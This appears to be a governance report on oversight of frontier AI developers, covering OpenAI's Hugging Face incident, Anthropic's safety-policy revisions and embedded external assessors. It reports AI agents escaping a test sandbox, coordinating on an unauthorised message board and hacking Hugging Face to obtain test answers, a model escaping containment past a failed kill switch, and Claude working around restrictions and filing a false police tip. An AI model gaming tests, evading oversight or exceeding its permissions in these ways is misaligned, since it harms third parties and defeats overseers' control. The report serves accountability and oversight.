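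No leading developer appears to have an audit team devoted to model safety. Microsoft has made the clearest public commitment, by placing its safety framework under internal audit. Stock exchange rules put little pressure on these developers to have internal auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have them, but Nasdaq, where Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic trade, does not. Large companies generally employ internal auditors anyway, mainly to examine accounts, legal compliance and information security. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have a reason to extend that work to AI, because internal audit is the simplest way to fill the Code's assurance role.

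### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, is the source for most of the dates given here.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
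| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the hacking tests; on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After a system failure, responders find serious tampering and open a security incident |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
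| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May did not make its importance clear to the people who would need to know. Responders came across it again on 27 June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. These leaders had the damaged system repaired. Testing resumed two days later, and the break-in began four days after that.

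The on-call staff's response was partly understandable, because they were watching a test in which models were supposed to attack things, and the activity they saw on 27 June was still inside OpenAI. But someone who had known about the forbidden internet access in May might well have advised them differently. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on the early signals. The technical report says they "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter article says they "should have".

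Nobody noticed what happened after the restart either. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal auditor could have found this gap beforehand, without knowing much about AI, by asking for a list of tests that had no monitoring.

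CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's own dates support this. The company realized its agent was responsible a week after the break-in ended, and only because it was investigating a different alert. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was worried that it was a victim itself.

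### What outsiders and the board could see

On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page investigation focused on how the agents worked together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day testing resumed and excludes the sighting in late May, the advice of 27 June and the discovery on 20 July.

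The limited period was reasonable for a study of the models' behaviour, but it means that the main outside investigation did not examine how people at OpenAI handled the warnings. The public has to rely on the company's account for that. The account is fairly credible where it admits mistakes, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them, but it may have left out others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that state attorneys general have been asking questions, and they can demand documents that METR and Redwood did not see.

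It is not publicly known when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee first heard about these events. It must have known about the incident by 24 July, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing it "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Executives received regular reports once OpenAI understood the scale of the problem. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the committee had learned of the earlier failures in May and June.

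If the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board in early July, the committee, made up of part-time directors, very probably did not know either. The committee could have asked OpenAI to keep the tests closed on 7 July, and the company would have found it awkward to refuse, but Kolter and his colleagues had no reason to ask.

### Two pauses and new rules for stopping

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks while it tightened security. It cited the Hugging Face incident and its preliminary finding about Astra's hacking ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold for ten more days.

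A second containment failure followed on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from the day of the escape until 1 October. In the summer, the company had taken almost two months after the first sighting to decide to stop the tests. The September response is the best available evidence that it had learned to react faster, although the failed kill switch suggests that parts of the new system were not ready.

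OpenAI's August plan also changes how staff should handle warnings:

- A scale of severity will determine which kinds of behaviour staff must report upward.
- Named teams, including security and safety staff, will have to take part in the response.
- The rules will specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.
- Severe automated alerts will trigger the 30-minute deadline for checking or pausing an activity.

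These changes address what went wrong in May, June and July fairly directly. OpenAI says that by 18 November it also had a central system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that frontier training ran without live internet access. The faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff on duty decided that no halt was necessary. The severity scale might have helped if it had required them to consult someone who knew about the events of May.

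The plan does not set a deadline for telling the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says that the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group have reviewed its response to the incident, but a review afterward does not give the committee early warning. OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day when any model escapes a test environment, which would take one email per escape. OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework after the incident.

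### Anthropic's slow discovery

Anthropic had a less serious problem of the same kind. On 9 October 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

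In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, so detectives probably spent little time on it. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The two companies' delays seem to have had different causes. At OpenAI, people saw the warning signs but did not pass them on effectively. In the Philadelphia case, there is no public sign that anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and kept quiet, so better rules for escalating concerns might have made no difference. If an Anthropic director had asked in August whether Claude had contacted any police forces, staff could have said no and believed it. Anthropic mainly needed better monitoring of what its models did online, while OpenAI needed both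 that and a way to connect what different teams already knew.

The comparison slightly favours Anthropic, because the harm was much smaller and the company published its findings after searching its own records. But it had less excuse for being slow, because it had already disclosed in July that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests, so it knew by then that its models could reach real websites.

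### A letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. About a week later, they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Wang had helped lead the programme on safety cases.

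Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, do not quote the company's stated reasons for dismissing them, but they answer several accusations:

| Accusation | Their answer |
|---|---|
| They leaked information about a new, less monitorable model design to The Information, a technology news site | They did not, and do not know who did |
| Korbak and Balesni dealt improperly with outside organisations | Both acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time |
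| Wang had access to an executive's email | The executive had granted it for recruiting; Wang asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

They also mention a rumour about a memo for the board, which they say nobody at the company had raised with them.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A developer has to protect information that could help a competitor or a hacker, and deliberately reading an executive's email would be serious. The letter gives only one side's account, which is not enough to decide who was right.

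The effect on other employees is easier to judge. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that seemed normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, everyone at the company must guess what is allowed. Cautious people will share less, even if the company dismissed the three for legitimate reasons. That would be particularly damaging in safety work, where a researcher may need to ask METR or a colleague on another team whether a strange result is dangerous. As a modest remedy, they want OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns.

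Encouragingly, Balesni also writes in the letter that he talked with board members and senior executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning readable, so a safety researcher at OpenAI could talk to directors without waiting for a formal report. The committee could interview a dozen researchers without their managers present to find out whether the dismissals have frightened others.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

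The three researchers also urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its plans for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic had pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

The Hugging Face incident had strengthened the case for this. Outside evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so these evaluators would never have tested it.

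GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends that assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The reports should cover how a developer monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The paper also recommends a clear procedure for assessors to escalate their concerns.

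OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, should follow |
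| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

The nonprofit Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with unpublished tests and records of past training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power and office space.

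Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. If Transluce found another prototype behaving like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could therefore tell the directors but not the public.

This arrangement lets the committee learn substantially more, because it will have at least one detailed report on internal models that no executive has edited. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can appeal beyond its contact at the company to the executives and the committee, or go to the committee directly. The public gains much less and has to trust the directors to act on what they read.

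Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also lets the company keep an unwelcome remark out of print by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

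The programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work.

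The pilot's short duration may be the bigger weakness. A team that works from December to January can examine old records, but it will not be there when someone notices something strange in May. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The law did not require OpenAI to start this work, and a limited programme would be worth having if it led to a permanent one.

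### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR published two assessments of Anthropic in November 2026, one of which challenged a document that the company's board relies on. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. It found that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

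Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each generation of models. If models improve twice as fast, a safeguard that takes six months to develop has to cope with what used to be a year's progress by the time it is ready.

METR, an outside organisation with access to internal data, concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The report had already passed through Anthropic's internal review. These reports are the main regular account of the danger that directors and trustees receive, so they may have had too reassuring a picture for about three months. The understatement may not have been deliberate, since research speed is hard to measure and employees living through a rapid change can easily misjudge it.

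Readers of the public version have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic argued that this evidence could help other developers speed up, which is plausible because details of how a company uses AI to accelerate research would be valuable to competitors. But a company could use the same argument to hide embarrassing evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so. Anthropic's directors can, and presumably would, ask to see the redacted material.

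*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) had questioned in October whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. METR's findings address part of that concern, since an evaluator that Anthropic controlled would probably not have criticised the company's risk report within weeks of its stock market flotation. The redactions still give reason to doubt that the oversight is meaningful.

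Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on expected progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not establish that.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trustees have the power to approve the reviewers, so executives cannot just pick a friendly one. But the right does not cover every incident or release between reports, and the trustees have to suspect a problem before they ask. METR's criticism of the August report gives them good reason to request a review of the next one.

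### Staff concern in November

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

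Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

It is hard to know how common these views are, because "many" employees in a news report could mean thirty or a thousand. There is firmer evidence that large numbers of OpenAI's staff had already spoken up, since Korbak and colleagues report that 394 signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees may talk to reporters because nobody inside the company will listen, or because they have already persuaded their managers and want to influence governments or competitors.

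Senior leaders at both companies had probably heard the same worries, since hundreds of their employees shared them. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic announced its pause in releases six days after the Axios report.

Bad news seems to reach directors at these companies reasonably well once many people know it. Directors are much more likely to miss an odd result that only one team has seen, like the message board in late May. The people who saw it needed a rule requiring them to report it and a colleague whose job was to compare it with other teams' findings. An anonymous hotline would not have helped them, because they had no wrongdoing to report and no reason to call a journalist.

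## Commitments to review and improve safety frameworks

Safety frameworks go out of date quickly because models gain unforeseen abilities and incidents expose rules that don't work. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all provide for a review at least once a year, but none requires the new version to be stricter than the old one. OpenAI left its main framework unchanged for at least 17 months, and in that time one of its models advanced beyond what the framework covered. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years and dropped its promise to pause during that time.

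### What continuous improvement means

Management standards treat improvement as a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, applies this cycle to companies that develop or use AI systems. A company sets objectives, takes steps to achieve them and audits the results, which its top managers review at regular intervals. When something goes wrong, the company must find the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked.

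Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, promises that a safeguard will block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and its testers find that it blocks only 92%. Halden could strengthen the safeguard until it meets the target, or it could use its right to edit the framework and lower the target to 90%. Only the first would be an improvement, but Halden could describe either as a review and remain in full compliance with its framework.

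ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies largely choose their own objectives, so it doesn't rule out weakening a safety commitment. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard's cycle of review and improvement, but not that its models are safe. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and, thirteen months later, dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" the standard, a weaker claim than following it.

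### Who must review a framework, and who approves changes

The state laws require developers to explain how they will keep their frameworks up to date. The law firm note *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from Morrison Foerster, lists the criteria that trigger an update among a framework's required contents. Since a developer must also comply with its framework, a specific trigger becomes enforceable. If Halden wrote that it would review its framework whenever a model escaped a test environment, it could face a penalty for skipping that review. It would run much less risk of a penalty if it only listed "factors we may consider".

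The Code of Practice comes closer to the management standard. A signatory must assess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. A serious incident can count as reasonable grounds. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework, the reasons for them and the corrections needed.

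| Document | When the company must review it | Who approves a change | Who learns of a change, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | At least once a year | The company chooses | The public, within 30 days of a material change, with reasons |
| Framework under the Code of Practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | The company chooses | The AI Office, within five business days |
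| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | At least once a year | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | No deadline |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months | No final approver named | The public, within 30 days of a material update, with reasons |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No fixed interval | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The public, on or before the day the change takes effect |

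Anthropic is the only developer whose directors must consent to a change in its safety framework. At OpenAI, lawyers run the process for updating the Frontier Governance Framework, and several executives may propose changes. OpenAI presents material updates to its Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish company "for oversight", which does not clearly give either body a vote. The committee could perhaps block an update by using its separate approval right over safety matters.

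Anthropic's notice rule goes further than the state laws require, because the company must publish a new rule before relying on it. The lack of a fixed review interval matters little in practice because the policy changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires an outside firm to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That review covers only procedure, so a company that carefully followed a weak policy would pass.

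### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and has publicly revised it once, in April 2025. The trial version barred the release of any model that still rated "High" for persuasion after safeguards. The 2025 revision no longer tracks persuasion and leaves it to other OpenAI policies, such as the company's rules on political campaigning.

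OpenAI also promised in 2025 to review the framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". Not For Private Gain found the text unchanged in September 2026. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by reviewing the document and deciding not to change it. But a careful reviewer would have noticed that it predated the October 2025 restructuring. The framework did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, or that the Safety and Security Committee could halt a release.

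A more serious lapse concerned the "Critical" level. The framework set no safeguards for models at that level, on the understanding that OpenAI would update it before any model got there. In August 2026, prompted by the Hugging Face incident and its own early findings about GPT-6 Astra, the company said it would make the update. It then confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity and released the model two days later without having revised the framework.

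Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising its protections. OpenAI could reply that safeguards designed around a real model may work better than a list drawn up a year earlier, and the measures it took for Astra were substantial. But an earlier standard would have been written without a finished product waiting for approval.

### The separate document for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and presents the newer document as applying the relevant parts to legal requirements. It wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, free of statutory definitions and computing thresholds.

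| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covers models that only staff use | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties if it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Stopping development | Requires a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt, but OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
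| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Legal force | Voluntary | California can sue over a breach |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down". That description is fair when applied to stopping development, which is the most important difference for a board. The two documents differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest, because the older promise also depends on OpenAI's judgement. The newer document is broader on manipulation, a danger close to the one OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025, but it sets no danger levels for manipulation and describes the work as exploratory.

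OpenAI's wording on internal use could cause it legal trouble. According to Morrison Foerster's list of the statute's requirements, a framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's framework addresses only the circumvention risk. It would seem not to cover an internal model that helped an employee design a weapon without evading oversight, although the statute plainly does. California's attorney general could reasonably ask OpenAI to fill the gap.

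Keeping two documents lets OpenAI make ambitious promises without risking penalties, but it also lets the company weaken or ignore them without breaching the framework that California enforces.

The Hugging Face incident should have given OpenAI grounds for an early assessment under the Code. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows only formatting edits to the Frontier Governance Framework's web page on 10 September, when OpenAI removed a loading indicator and changed the page title. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the framework is a separate file and OpenAI does not have to publish its assessments. OpenAI's own timetable requires an assessment for California by 1 January 2027.

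OpenAI has changed its practices faster than it has updated its frameworks. For example, it has added reviews before staff use a new model and before release. If such rules exist only in announcements, staff and directors have to work out which statement governs a decision.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Regular revision was one of the promises in Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI notes, and the company has kept it.

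| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tied each level of capability to required safeguards, with a pause if they were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model was far from danger; lengthened the testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the threshold for AI research in two |
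| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral commitment to pause; added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
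| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold and the group of staff who see unredacted Risk Reports |

Several of these changes affected who had authority as well as the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. This reason is practical, because waiting for directors who meet every few months would delay better tests. But the change also let executives and staff choose the evidence the directors would later rely on.

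The Roadmap is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the management cycle. It sets public goals with target dates, and the company grades itself on them. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal system at least as good at breaking the company's weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run since April.

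Anthropic's goals are not firm commitments, but it says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot meet it. That is the right rule for an improvement plan. Anthropic also assesses its own work, so a director would want someone else to repeat the comparison with the bounty hunters.

### The decision to drop the pause

The safety levels in Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

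On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to write a case about the risk of misaligned models, but would not have triggered an automatic pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its whole system of thresholds.

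Anthropic presented the new version as a way to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and make its decisions more transparent. It argued mainly that competitors would probably keep developing AI regardless. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already added a related exception to its framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

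Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and that others ask why anyone else should make a promise Anthropic could not keep. He also asks how much the company benefited from people who acted on the promise. For example, an engineer might have chosen Anthropic over a better-paid job partly because of it.

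Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy. He adds that earlier versions specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. According to Mowshowitz, he also considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky joined the company after it had made those commitments.

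The warning is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it does little for people who relied on the headline promise. A promise to stop is most valuable when competitors don't stop, because stopping then puts a company at a disadvantage. The exception made the promise weakest, from the start, in the situation where people most wanted it to hold.

The board had to approve the change, but the changelog does not record how the directors voted in February or what the trustees advised. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only seven weeks later, so they could not have blocked the change on their own. The trust was created to protect Anthropic's mission, and a short published statement from the trustees would have shown whether they agreed with the change.

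Anthropic retained two commitments to delay. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither commitment applies when several developers with uneven safeguards are racing each other.

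### The threshold Anthropic met in November

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress.

Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally improve models ninefold in a year. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement, not 18-fold. In July the company added that AI's help does not count if it only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold.

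On 10 November 2026, eight days before it priced its shares, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An earlier version of the filing had stated that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

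Acting on a forecast is sensible because faster progress is measured only after the research that caused it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast because they haven't seen it, and the filing does not identify the future models or include how much acceleration the company expects.

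The policy does not require a pause at this threshold. It sets out these plans instead:

- Ambitious security research against the world's best-equipped attackers.
- Records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats from both staff and models.
- Systematic tests of Claude's tendencies, including tests of whether the testing methods work.
- Internal attacks on its safeguards that outperform the bug bounty programme.
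- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Some of this work was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and in October it outperformed bug bounty participants, at least on weapons safeguards. Its more demanding recommendations at this threshold include controls that even the chief executive could not easily bypass. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

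Anthropic could argue that no existing model triggers the policy's compulsory outside review. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and it applies that label to particular models. Anthropic's November determination was about its overall pace, and a day earlier the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The trustees can avoid this argument by requesting a full outside review of the next Risk Report, which is due by February 2027.

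Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On 30 November it paused general releases of new advanced models, which the threshold plans did not require. It updated its policy page two days later, but the July version was still the latest. Anthropic's directors could make this extra caution more durable by writing the conditions for ending the pause into the policy.

### Revisions at other developers

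Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 to add the risks of harmful manipulation and of models resisting human control. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Previously, these models needed a review only before external release. The company promised to update the framework at least once a year.

Microsoft's 2025 framework calls for a discussion of possible improvements every six months, and the company's chief responsible AI officer reviews changes before they are adopted. Meta published a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The delay did not break any law, because SB 53 was not yet in force.

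### A test for weakening

Companies tend to describe any revision to a safety framework as an improvement, and long changelogs make it hard for a director to disagree. It helps to ask whether the new version would allow a model that the old one would have blocked.

Anthropic weakened its safety framework in February 2026. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a danger threshold without the required safeguards had to wait. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may let it proceed if they judge that its benefits justify the risk. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing. The new Risk Reports give directors better information but do not by themselves stop a model from proceeding. A weaker rule may be wiser for the reasons Anthropic gives about competitors, but directors should judge that claim separately,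 on its merits.

The May 2025 revision is harder to judge. Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model. Eight days after that version took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. If Anthropic's security could not have stopped such an employee, the revision allowed a release that the old version would have delayed.

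Nobody outside the company knows whether that was so. Anthropic called the revision minor and reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from the many users who might trick a model than from the few employees able to steal one. This reasoning is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it several months before the launch.

Under this test, removing a useless rule counts as a weakening, so directors also need to examine the company's reasons. The test also misses useful changes that neither block a model nor unblock one, such as the trust's right to request an outside review. Even so, a board could require executives to answer the question in writing before it votes on a revision, and publish the answer with the justification that SB 53 already requires.

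## Evidence on whether board and executive oversight reduces risk

Nobody has measured whether board or executive oversight makes frontier AI safer. The best evidence comes from banks and is mixed. American banks with powerful risk officers had smaller losses on their worst days, but a law that required banks to set up risk committees had no detectable effect of its own.

### What would count as evidence

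An overseer can reduce risk by changing a decision, making failures rarer or smaller, or getting mistakes corrected sooner. Evidence of any of these effects has to show that events would have gone differently without the overseer.

The easiest effect of oversight to observe is a changed decision. For example, OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two model delays, but executives might have delayed those models anyway. Minutes showing that the committee refused a launch that executives wanted would be much stronger evidence.

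Serious failures are too rare for their number to show whether oversight works. If ten developers each had a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident every year, there would be one about every five years on average. If good oversight halved that chance, there would be one about every ten years, and it would take many decades to detect the difference. Smaller incidents are more common, but a company that looks harder finds more of them. If Halden, the imaginary developer, reports twelve incidents in a year and a rival reports two, Halden may simply have better monitoring.

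Speed of correction is easier to measure. OpenAI reacted much faster when a model escaped in September than it had before the Hugging Face break-in. But journalists and attorneys general were asking questions by then, so the faster reaction cannot be attributed to the directors alone.

An organisation chart is weaker evidence than any of these. OpenAI's 2023 board would have looked excellent on such a chart, but it could not make its dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman last.

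### Outside ratings of developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

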